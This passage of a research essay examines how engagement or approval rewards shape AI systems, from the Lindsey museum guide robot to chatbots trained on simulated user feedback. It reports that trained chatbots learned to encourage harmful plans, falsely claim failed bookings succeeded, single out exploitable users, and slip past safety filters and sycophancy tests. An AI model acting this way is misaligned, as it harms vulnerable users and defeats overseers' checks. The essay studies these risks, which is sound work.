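Lindsey, a wheeled guide with a touchscreen, speakers and a head with moving eyes, was closer to Minerva. It worked at The Collection, a free museum in Lincoln, England, where it offered four tours of the archaeology gallery, on death, tools, religion and art. The death tour had six stops and the others had five each. The robot was popular, giving more than 2,300 tours in 103 days, but visitors completed only about 18% of them. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) took the low completion rate as a reason to let the robot learn.

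On the original tour, Lindsey visited the exhibits in a fixed order and visitors chose whether to hear more about each one. In the learning version, the robot chose both the order of the exhibits and whether to add a longer description. It had 11 actions, including going to each exhibit, describing it, describing it further and ending the tour. Rules prevented nonsensical actions, such as describing an exhibit before reaching it. Visitors could still stop the tour or walk away at any time.

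The reward came from the video model, which here scored engagement about once a second. The program classed the average score for each action as low, medium or high, each covering a third of the scale. It then drew the reward at random from that third. An action earned about 0.17 points on average if engagement was low, 0.5 if it was medium and 0.83 if it was high, however long the action took. Because all these averages are above zero, the reward implicitly favours longer tours, as Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge. For example, ten actions at medium engagement earn 5 points on average, while four at high engagement earn 3.3.

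#### How Lindsey chose what to do

Lindsey's algorithm was Upper Confidence Bound Value Iteration (UCBVI). It keeps a table of how often each action in each situation led to each next situation. A situation here included the tour, the exhibits already seen, the previous action and the engagement level during it. Before every tour, the algorithm works backwards from the last possible step to the first and gives each action a value:

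Q(s,a) = r(s) + b(s,a) + expected value of the next situation

Here r(s) is the engagement reward and b(s,a) is a bonus for actions the robot has rarely tried. At each step the robot takes the allowed action with the highest Q. After the tour, it updates the table with what happened and recalculates Q.

The bonus replaces the random choices that simpler learners use to explore. For Lindsey it was

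b = √(1/N + (H − h)/(20N))

where N is the number of times the robot has tried that action in that situation, and H − h is the number of steps left, which is also the most the bonus can be. With 20 steps left, the bonus is 1 after two tries and 0.1 after 200. An action that the robot has hardly tried can therefore beat one that reliably earns high engagement. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the untested action turns out well, the robot has found something better, and if it doesn't, the bonus shrinks and the robot stops choosing it.

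Data from museum tours is slow to collect, so the researchers filled the table with thousands of earlier tours. The robot therefore started with plenty of data on the old route and could concentrate on exploring alternatives. The researchers also found that their version of the algorithm favoured actions it had tried a few times over actions it had never tried, so the robot repeated a new behaviour over several tours before turning to another. This usefully kept Lindsey's conduct fairly consistent from one visitor to the next. Even so, by the start of 2022 the robot had explored only about 13% of the possible combinations of situation and action.

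#### What changed on the tours

Lockdown stopped the tours in 2020. They resumed in December 2021, and Lindsey then learned for eight weeks. Visitors saw 22.8% more stops per tour than in the earlier period, and the share of completed tours rose by about 30%. If that increase is relative to the 18% in the first analysis, about 23% of tours were completed.

The researchers then restored the old fixed tour for two weeks, and the number of stops and the completion rate fell to about their earlier values. This reversal is the best evidence in any of the three trials. If the gains had come from people's pleasure at being out of the house again, they should have continued after the old tour returned. But two weeks is short, and February visitors may differ from Christmas holiday visitors.

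Some of what the robot learned looks sensible. Lindsey gave the longer description more often at the beginning of a tour, and at later stops only when engagement was medium or high. A good human guide might also give shorter descriptions to a group that was losing interest.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning. Visitors on the old tour decided whether to hear extra detail, but on the new one the robot decided. Each decision had given visitors a moment to reconsider the whole tour, so removing these decisions could have raised the completion rate without any learning. The freedom to reorder the exhibits may also have helped by itself, for instance by putting a popular object first. A control tour in which the robot made the same kinds of choices at random would have shown how much the engagement signal contributed. The sculpture study also lacked this control.

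The extra detail also makes a long tour weaker evidence of interest, because a visitor who didn't ask for it may only be waiting politely. Del Duchetto and Hanheide mention an earlier project, with four museum robots over five years, which found that long presentations without interaction drive audiences away. The reward gave their robot some incentive to avoid this, since it received no further reward once a visitor left.

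### Why measured engagement fell

Lindsey's reward was measured engagement, yet measured engagement was lower during the robot's eight weeks of learning than before the pandemic or in the two weeks after that period. Engagement did become steadier, staying at the same level from one action to the next almost half the time. On the old tours, it had been equally likely to rise, fall or stay the same.

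Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made it harder for the video model to detect engagement. But the scores recovered when the learned policy was switched off and the robot returned to the old tour for two weeks. Those weeks also came after the museum had reopened, so if masks had lowered every score since the reopening, the scores should have stayed low. The recovery points towards the policy instead.

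The test doesn't rule out an effect of face masks. England's rule on face coverings in indoor public places lapsed in late January 2022, shortly before the learning phase ended. Visitors in the two later weeks were therefore probably less likely to wear masks than most of those who met the learning robot, and the scores could have recovered for that reason. A record of who wore a mask, or a check of the video model on the same people with and without one, would show whether masks explain the recovery.

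There are other explanations, and more than one may be true. Unrequested detail may have bored people. The exploration bonus sent the robot through unfamiliar sequences, some of them presumably bad. A longer tour can also lower average engagement because people tire, even if no single stop gets duller. For example, if a visitor's engagement is 0.7 at the first stop and 0.6 at the second, and the visitor then leaves, the average is 0.65. If the robot gets the visitor to stay for a third stop at 0.4, the average drops to about 0.57 while the sum rises from 1.3 to 1.7. The robot was maximising a sum, so the third stop would be a gain by its objective.

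The fall in engagement therefore doesn't show that the algorithm failed, because the robot could collect more total reward from visitors who were less engaged on average. Whether the third stop was worthwhile for the visitor is a separate question, since someone can enjoy the last exhibit less than the first and still be glad to have seen it.

Later accounts of the project mostly omit the fall. *Learning on the Job*, a University of Lincoln news item about the trial, reports the extra stops and the higher completion rate and says that the robot "learned to maintain the engagement of users for longer". That wording is defensible if it means only that people stayed. *Guiding Robot Guides*, a policy briefing by Del Duchetto, Baxter and colleagues (2023), goes further and says that adapting tours to engagement leads to "higher visitor satisfaction", which the trial did not measure.

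### Whether visitors wanted to stay

The museum trials make it likely that a robot can learn from an engagement signal among ordinary visitors, in a real building and with poor sensors. Most of the evidence comes from Lindsey, whose behaviour changed in ways that depended on the signal and whose longer tours disappeared when the learned policy was removed. Minerva's data support only the broad preference for friendliness. The sculpture's results would look much the same if the algorithm had learned nothing and variety alone had engaged visitors.

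The closest recent counterpart, a shopping-mall trial by Song and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison. Their robot stood beside the floor maps on two storeys for 12 days. They collected 480 interactions for each of three rewards and kept the hardware, available actions and setting the same. This design can show what difference the choice of reward makes, which a trial with a single reward cannot, but it doesn't replace a random baseline.

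None of the three museum trials measured whether people regretted the time they had spent, had felt pressure to stay, or were any better off. The Toronto questionnaire came closest, with a scale for perceived safety that might have picked up some discomfort, but the scale's internal consistency was low. Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is a common minimum, was 0.52 for the architects' version and 0.27 for the learning version. The researchers also approached only people who had interacted with the sculpture and finished their visit, so they could not hear from anyone who took one look and left.

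The main outcomes for Lindsey were the number of stops and the completion rate, which are good measures only if a full tour is better than a partial one. The museum is free and the gallery has many other things to look at, so someone who leaves the robot after three exhibits may have had as much of the tour as they wanted. An 18% completion rate could reflect a dull guide or many satisfied visitors with other plans. Asking visitors on the touchscreen at the end whether the tour had been too short, too long or about right would have helped to distinguish these explanations, though only for those who were still there.

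Visitors who had already left are harder to ask, but Lindsey's software recorded whether each tour reached its end, the visitor stopped it, or the visitor abandoned it. A rise in abandoned tours relative to stopped ones might have hinted that people found it awkward to say they'd had enough, but the reward did not use this distinction.

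## Why an engagement reward can favour clinging and manipulation

The museum trials recorded how long visitors stayed, but not whether they wanted to. We can still calculate which behaviours would earn a robot the most reward if it found them. An engagement reward can favour holding on to people in four ways. Reward adds up over time, so longer visits earn more. Sensors can give a high score to something people dislike. A robot that plans ahead can earn more by changing people so they are easier to keep. And a robot that can tell people apart can pressure those who give in. Each of these can happen without the others, so a designer has to address each one separately.

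### Points that add up

Suppose a guide robot can give a lively tour of three stops, which earns 0.5 points per stop, or a dull tour of six stops, which earns 0.3 points per stop, and visitors finish both. The lively tour earns 1.5 points in total and the dull one earns 1.8, so the robot learns to give the dull tour even though its sensors measure engagement correctly. Lindsey's always-positive reward had the same bias towards length.

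Discounting weakens the bias. The last three stops of the dull tour repeat the first three, but each counts only γ³ as much. The dull tour earns more reward when 0.3 × (1 + γ³) is more than 0.5, or when γ is above about 0.87. Robots that learn turn by turn have used values of γ above and below this threshold, so two robots with the same reward could learn different tours.

In the extreme case, a learner that never receives a negative reward may go round in circles collecting points and never finish its task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias.

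Dividing the total by the number of stops removes the advantage of length, so the lively tour scores 0.5 and the dull one 0.3. But it creates a bias towards short tours. If the lively tour had a fourth stop worth 0.4, the average would drop to 0.475, and the robot would leave that stop out even if visitors would have enjoyed it. In the extreme case, the robot would show only its best exhibit and then end the tour.

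Fixing the length of an episode, the stretch of time over which the program adds up reward, may or may not help. If every episode lasts six steps and the steps after a visitor leaves score zero, the totals are still 1.5 and 1.8. If visitors have to stay for six stops whatever the robot does, as in a laboratory session, the lively style earns 3 points and the dull one 1.8. In a museum, the episode could also be a whole day, with the robot starting again whenever a new group arrives. What counts then is the number of points per unit of time, including the wait between groups. If the wait is as long as w stops, the lively and dull tours earn

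1.5 / (3 + w)  and  1.8 / (6 + w)

The lively tour is better when w is less than 12. The robot would learn to let people leave when others will arrive soon, and to try to keep them when the hall is nearly empty. This correction would probably make little difference for a companion robot in the home of someone who lives alone, because it has no other visitors.

A designer can also subtract points for each stop. With a deduction of 0.4, the lively tour earns 0.3 points and the dull one loses 0.6. With a deduction of 0.6, both lose points, and the robot does best by not starting a tour at all. The size of the deduction can therefore determine whether a robot clings to people or hurries them out. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, isolates this effect. The learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the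 episode. If each step earns +1, it should keep going, and if each step earns −1, it should end the episode at once.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Length bias would exist even with perfect sensors. A gap between the score and the designer's aim can also mislead a robot, even when all visits last the same time. Researchers often describe this gap with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines start aiming for it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the system towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data. For example, the video model that scored Lindsey's visitors was trained only on ordinary museum visits, so its score for an unusual behaviour would be very unreliable.

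*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the reward is 60% true quality and 40% something spurious. The same weights could be used to reward an imaginary museum robot, where the spurious part is how much visitors stare. The robot can tell a story, recite dates or jerk its head towards the visitor, which is unpleasant but makes people stare.

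| Behaviour | Frequency before training | Quality | Staring | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 60% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Dates | 38% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Head jerk | 2% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |

Before training, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.89, which would reassure most designers. If the robot then draws candidate behaviours at random and performs the one with the highest reward, average quality depends on how many it draws. Average quality is 0.64 with one candidate and rises to 0.75 with four, because the robot can usually choose a story over the dates. With a hundred, it falls to 0.28, because the candidates nearly always include a head jerk, which earns more reward than a story.

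Language models can follow the same curve. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that when Gao and colleagues trained models on a learned reward, the reward kept rising while an independent measure of quality first improved and then got worse. Wahi also points out that picking the highest-scoring candidate is enough to exploit a faulty score. So if a robot's software generated many possible replies and picked the one with the highest predicted engagement, the robot could drift into bad behaviour without any further learning.

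An imperfect score doesn't always cause a decline. In Wahi's example, a score that is wrong by the same amount for every output leaves their ranking unchanged. A camera that overrates every visitor by 0.1 would be harmless in this sense if the robot made one choice per visit. But if the robot adds up its reward over a visit, it gains an extra 0.1 at every step, which makes long visits score even higher.

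*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports mathematical results showing that the effect of very strong optimisation also depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. Extreme errors are probably relatively common when the measure is time spent near a robot. A very good story might keep somebody for ten extra minutes, but a robot blocking the doorway could keep them for an hour.

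### Changing the person

A learner that plans over many steps may also gain by changing people, which neither of these problems requires. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) describe a recommender that manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions, as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. They call this *user tampering*. They wrote about news and social media, but the argument applies to any learner whose actions affect the people it learns from.

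They set it out in a causal influence diagram, where squares stand for decisions, circles for facts about the world, diamonds for rewards and arrows for influence. The simplest diagram has a recommendation that affects the record of the user's clicks, which in turn determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this leaves something out. Imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for the user's hidden interests, and that adds a path:

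recommendation → hidden interests → later clicks → reward

A recommender rewarded for clicks is meant to get them by matching people's interests, but it receives the same reward if it gets them by changing those interests. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the two conditions for an incentive to do this: the content must influence the user's opinion, and the changed opinion must influence the reward. Both probably hold for a companion robot, since what it says today can affect how much somebody wants its company tomorrow.

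A path in the diagram shows only that tampering is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the recommender could get more reward by influencing the user's interests. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its trained policy makes a different choice than it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change people. Like the earlier definition of manipulation, this one doesn't require intention.

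#### The simulation

To see whether a learner would exploit tampering, they simulated a recommender that showed a user 30 political articles one at a time. It chose each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earned one point per click. Its only inputs were the number of articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked. It trained on five simulated users. The most left-wing user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking any other.

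The researchers also built in a way for recommendations to change users. When left-wing or right-wing users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely on average to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The recommender used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones.

With left-wing users, the trained policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom it could not change, it recommended what that user already liked. The same phases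 appeared with left-wing and right-wing users who were not in its training.

In the middle phase, the system gives up some clicks now to gain more later. Showing the most left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers the chance of a click from 0.4 to 0.1, an expected loss of 0.3 clicks. If, for illustration, this raised the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.44, eight of those articles would make up the loss. Showing the right-wing article would then be worthwhile with twenty articles left, but not with five. A companion robot might do something similar by spending an evening agreeing that the neighbours are unfriendly. That may lead to less conversation than a good story would, but someone who stops seeing the neighbours has more time for the robot.

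The simulation can't show that real people would change like this, because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the users to do so. It does show that an ordinary algorithm can find such an opportunity by itself, but it is less clear how much tampering increases the reward. A simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, since the learner settled on tampering even though other policies earned about as much. But a third of the random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the simpler recommender polarised users too, and its rewards are a poor guide to what a harmless policy could earn.

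### How far ahead the robot looks

Whether a learner gains by giving up reward now for more later depends on its planning horizon, the number of future steps it takes into account. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would love them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and earns 100 for each later one, so it breaks even over two steps and gains over three. They also prove that, in simple cases with one permanent change of mind, any increase in the average reward per step makes the change worthwhile over a long enough horizon, because the system takes the loss once and gets the gain at every later step.

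A short horizon isn't safe either. Suppose a robot gets one point per minute of interaction, and a visitor is about to leave. The robot can say goodbye or plead with them to stay. Pleading has a 0.4 chance of keeping the visitor for five more minutes, so its expected gain is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. But if pleading also cuts the chance of a ten-minute return visit from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. A robot that counts only the current session will plead. Counting the next visit as well would lead it to say goodbye, provided that a point next time is worth more than two-thirds of a point now.

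Carroll and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. They mention that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid this. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve people's well-being, similarly argues that training on judgements from single sessions favours agreement and reassurance, even when they leave the person worse off later.

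Under ordinary discounting, a return visit would rarely affect what a robot learns. The Toronto sculpture's learning algorithm gave practically no weight to a reward an hour away, and even less to one a week away. For return visits to matter, the designer has to reward them explicitly. Companies already do something like this with recommendations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for long-term engagement and retention that Pinterest has deployed in several parts of its service.

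Rewarding return visits removes a reason for the robot to plead, but gives it a reason to foster dependence. If the robot raises the chance of a ten-minute return visit from 0.5 to 0.7, it gains 2 points on average, whether the visitor comes back for a good story or because the robot has convinced them that nobody else listens. Return visits alone may not show which reason applies. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study of people who used AI companions over time, found that longer use deepened both engagement and dependence.

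### Choosing whom to press

If the robot's description of the situation includes signs of loneliness or compliance, the robot can learn to treat lonely or compliant people differently from everyone else. The averages in the goodbye example hide how much this could matter. Suppose half the visitors are lonely and respond to pleading as follows, with a 0.5 chance of return for everyone if the robot just says goodbye:

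| Effect of pleading | Lonely visitors | Other visitors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying five more minutes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Points gained in this session | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of a return visit | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Points lost from the next visit | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Net result | +2.5 | −4.5 | −1 |

A robot that is rewarded for return visits, but can't tell lonely visitors from others, says goodbye to everyone. If it can tell them apart, it pleads with the lonely visitors to stay and politely lets the others go. Better perception therefore makes its behaviour worse, and an inspector who wasn't lonely would never see it plead.

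Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) warned early on, in *Unknowable Manipulators*, that social networks' algorithms could learn this kind of targeting. For example, an algorithm could show a student an advertisement for an energy drink when they are tired and exams are close. A more sophisticated algorithm might disturb the student's sleep to sell more drinks, or leave someone out of group conversations so that they feel lonely and respond to advertisements for a dating site. They compare this to a bar owner who gives out salty snacks. Such an algorithm creates the weakness it exploits, so changing people and targeting them can work together.

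This may be truer of companions than of advertisements. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that appeals to people's caring instincts will keep them longer the more attached they are to the AI. If this prediction is right, every visit that builds attachment would also raise the 0.7 in the table.

Robots increasingly have the information they would need to manipulate people. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use large language models, warns that such robots can infer people's habits and social relationships from what they observe in private spaces. A helpful robot needs much of the same information. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) contrasts a reminder that serves a goal the user has stated with a personalised prompt meant to deepen emotional attachment. The robot might need to know the user's evening routine to deliver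 either the reminder or the prompt.

### When the incentive has no effect

An incentive has little effect on a robot that can't act on it. A bandit algorithm doesn't plan, so it won't accept a lower reward now to make someone easier to keep engaged later. It can still learn to plead, because pleading is rewarded within the session, and it can target people if it receives a description of each person before it chooses an action.

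Selecting the best-performing learners can also bring long-term incentives back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, trained learners that were supposed to maximise only their immediate reward. In their test, defecting raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the next step's reward by a whole point, so these learners should always have defected, and they almost always did. The researchers then trained groups of learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In large groups, the learners often began to cooperate, as if they were planning ahead. A company could produce the same effect by running many robots and copying the settings of those with the best monthly figures. Some learners cooperated without this selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor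 of 0 kept cooperating because it seldom changed its action, and so it attributed the benefits of having cooperated a step earlier to its current cooperation.

Giving a robot only a small set of actions is a firmer limit. Lindsey had 11 actions, and Song and colleagues' mall robot chose among a few ways of speaking. With so few options, designers can check each one and remove any that would put pressure on people. They may still leave one in, as SoLeRo's sad face shows.

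Speech generated by a large language model removes this limit. Nadine, the humanoid robot in *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human-Robot Interactions*, produces its replies this way under a fixed set of instructions. Nobody can check in advance every sentence such a robot might say. As Wahi explains, a language model normally gives every possible sequence of words some probability, however small. The robot can therefore plead, flatter or guilt-trip even though nobody programmed it to, and training can make it do so more often. Wahi adds that some outputs are too rare for training to find in practice, but these tactics probably aren't, because they are common in the human writing that language models learn from.

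Developers have already combined open-ended conversation with engagement signals, though in text chat and not in robots. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) describes a system that plans several turns ahead and can use the total length of the person's replies as its reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models in public use whose reward comes mainly from a model of people's preferences and partly from models that predict user behaviour. Systems put pressure on users before generative AI, but *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, argues that generative AI has greatly increased the potential for harmful social behaviour in interfaces. Only experiments with trained language models can show whether the models learn such behaviour from their rewards.

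#### People who walk away

People who dislike pressure can also leave and not come back, which limits what a robot can gain from it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how far this protects people. Their user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, like someone eating crisps at a party who would rather have stopped. The forward-looking side decides whether to visit at all. Once there, it gets an average value v from each item (one story, say) and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it remains interested with probability q. But with probability p, the impulsive side goes on to the next item regardless. The expected number of items and the expected net value are

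items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a person whose impulsive side plays no part (p = 0) stays for 5 items and gains 2.5. At p = 0.5, they stay for 6 and gain 1.5. At p of about 0.71, they stay for 7.5 and gain nothing. At higher p, a visit would leave them worse off, so they stop coming and engagement drops to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the person with a net value of zero. Because people can stay away, the robot can't leave them worse off than if they hadn't visited, but it can still take away all the benefit of the visit.

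Even this protection assumes that people can roughly predict how a visit will turn out. A first-time visitor can't, and someone who feels sorry for the robot may keep returning to visits they don't enjoy. Losing visitors can also raise the average visit length. In the goodbye example, suppose each visit would last ten minutes without pleading, and the robot pleads with everyone. The average visit is then 12 minutes. Once the visitors who aren't lonely have stopped coming, the average rises to 13.5 minutes, so a company that watched only the average would think the robot had improved.

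### Good companions are engaging too

People also spend a long time with good company, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model. With p at 0, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the visit from 5 items to 10 and doubles its value from 2.5 to 5. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, unlike the bowl of crisps. Content can also become more valuable and harder to stop consuming at the same time, in which case engagement and value rise together at first, but value later falls.

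The reply shows that an engagement reward need not harm people. It also gives a good reason to expect early training to improve a dull robot, since telling better stories is one of the easier ways to keep visitors. It is also a reason to be careful about blaming companions for the loneliness of their heaviest users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that isolated people may be more likely to seek out an AI companion, so a correlation between heavy use and loneliness can't show which causes the other.

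But the reply doesn't help a designer decide whether longer visits are good, because the length of a visit doesn't show whether q or p has risen. The reply also doesn't justify what happens at the end of a visit. A good friend is interesting and also lets you go home, but a reward for minutes rewards only the first. An AI companion doesn't have to work against people's wish to leave. The same overview reports that Flourish, a companion app, didn't use manipulative farewells, and concludes that such farewells are a design choice.

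Rewarding human approval instead of engagement may cause the same problem. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, notes that its framework also covers systems that maximise human approval. If people can impulsively approve of things they wouldn't endorse on reflection, a robot trained on their ratings could learn to exploit that.

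## Whether systems trained on user feedback learn to manipulate

No published experiment seems to show a physical robot learning to manipulate people from an engagement reward. SoLeRo's sad face comes closest, but its makers supplied the expression, and people who linger around a sad-looking robot at a street fair may simply be enjoying it. The direct tests of whether training produces manipulation have been done on chatbots.

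Two robot studies each contain part of the missing experiment. In *RILI* (2022), a robot pushed blocks across a table to a person building a tower. Only the robot had information about which tower would earn the reward. Within 35 towers, it learned to pass the blocks in ways that led people to build that tower. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) calls a robot's behaviour influential if it changes what the person does and earns the robot more reward than its initial behaviour. That definition also covers a self-driving car that merges in front of an aggressive driver to slow them down, so influence in this sense is not always manipulation. In *RILI*, the reward was for the tower, and people who had agreed to build one had little reason to object to being influenced.

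Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, gave a robot arm five tricks borrowed from Turkish ice cream vendors, who tease customers by delaying the handover of the cone. The 91 participants enjoyed the tricks and were more engaged, but they trusted the robot less and felt less safe. A robot rewarded only for engagement would have kept the tricks, because its reward would not count the loss of trust or of feeling safe. However, the researchers programmed all the tricks, so the robot did not learn them from feedback.

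### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because these ratings are explicit, the experiment tests a reward for approval, not engagement. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from that user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10.

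The program kept the ten highest-rated of every 160 conversations as thumbs-up examples and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down examples. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. KTO needs only replies labelled good or bad, the kind of feedback users give companies for free. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

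| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
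| Political questions | Asks about a contested issue and reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of the action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One trained chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to sell medicine from the pharmacy was clever, and advised her how to avoid notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

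The rates of harm in these first runs are a poor guide to real use, because every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. In the action-advice setting, users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and rated the chatbot higher, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The more informative result is that the chatbot found behaviour its safety training had discouraged, even though it explored only by sampling its own replies at random.

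### Targeting a small minority

The researchers then made most of the therapy-talk users resistant, meaning that they rewarded sound advice. The chatbot's notes described these users as independent and the exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An ordinary training method thus produced the same kind of policy as that of the pleading robot in the previous section, which singled out lonely visitors because doing so earned more reward.

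The chatbot learned to target exploitable users even without a description of their weakness. In one variation, the notes described exploitable users as liking red and other users as liking blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another variation, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

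Targeting also made the problem hard to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, often showed little change even in chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users. When 2% of the users were exploitable, the tests showed no difference from the original model.

These chatbots did not need to plan far ahead, because most settings lasted one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not clearly increase harm. The experiment therefore supports the worry about immediate pressure and targeting better than the worry that systems will slowly change a person to get more reward later.

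### Safeguards that helped or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations only slightly, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

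They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped more, though none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model had access to the booking tool's failure, and its instructions named hidden errors as an example of deception, but it still missed many of these conversations.

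The filter failed in different ways in therapy talk and the political questions. It removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. A designer who filters out a robot's pleading could run into both failures, because a robot can keep people from leaving in many ways that no filter describes.

### Later experiments with simulated users

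In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were exploitable. For each user message, the model wrote five replies, and the GRPO algorithm reinforced those that scored better than the others. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated exploitable users than resistant ones.

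Larger models exploited people less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in action advice (0.81) and the political questions (0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed the action-advice setting step by step to resemble therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The correlation approached the therapy-talk result only after they also removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users. Larger models seem better both at following an explicit cue to be careful and at detecting and exploiting a tone that seeks approval.

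Safety training protected against exploitation in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two showed little or no exploitation. The training algorithm probably matters here. GRPO can reinforce a harmful reply only if one appears among five attempts at the same message, whereas the KTO procedure picked its examples from the extremes of 160 conversations and so could reinforce a rare one. Models could also raise their scores harmlessly in both advice settings by asking the user a question.

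A developer could not have predicted the outcome by examining the models beforehand. Three Qwen models of 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters began with no measurable exploitation in therapy conversations, but one ended up worse than the other two. All 11 models are small by 2026 standards, and it is not known whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests a reward closer to engagement by optimising language models to win over simulated audiences. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% rise in the promotion of harmful behaviour. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The figures are relative, so a large increase may start from a low rate, and a simulated audience may be persuaded by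 things that wouldn't persuade real people.

### Real users and longer conversations

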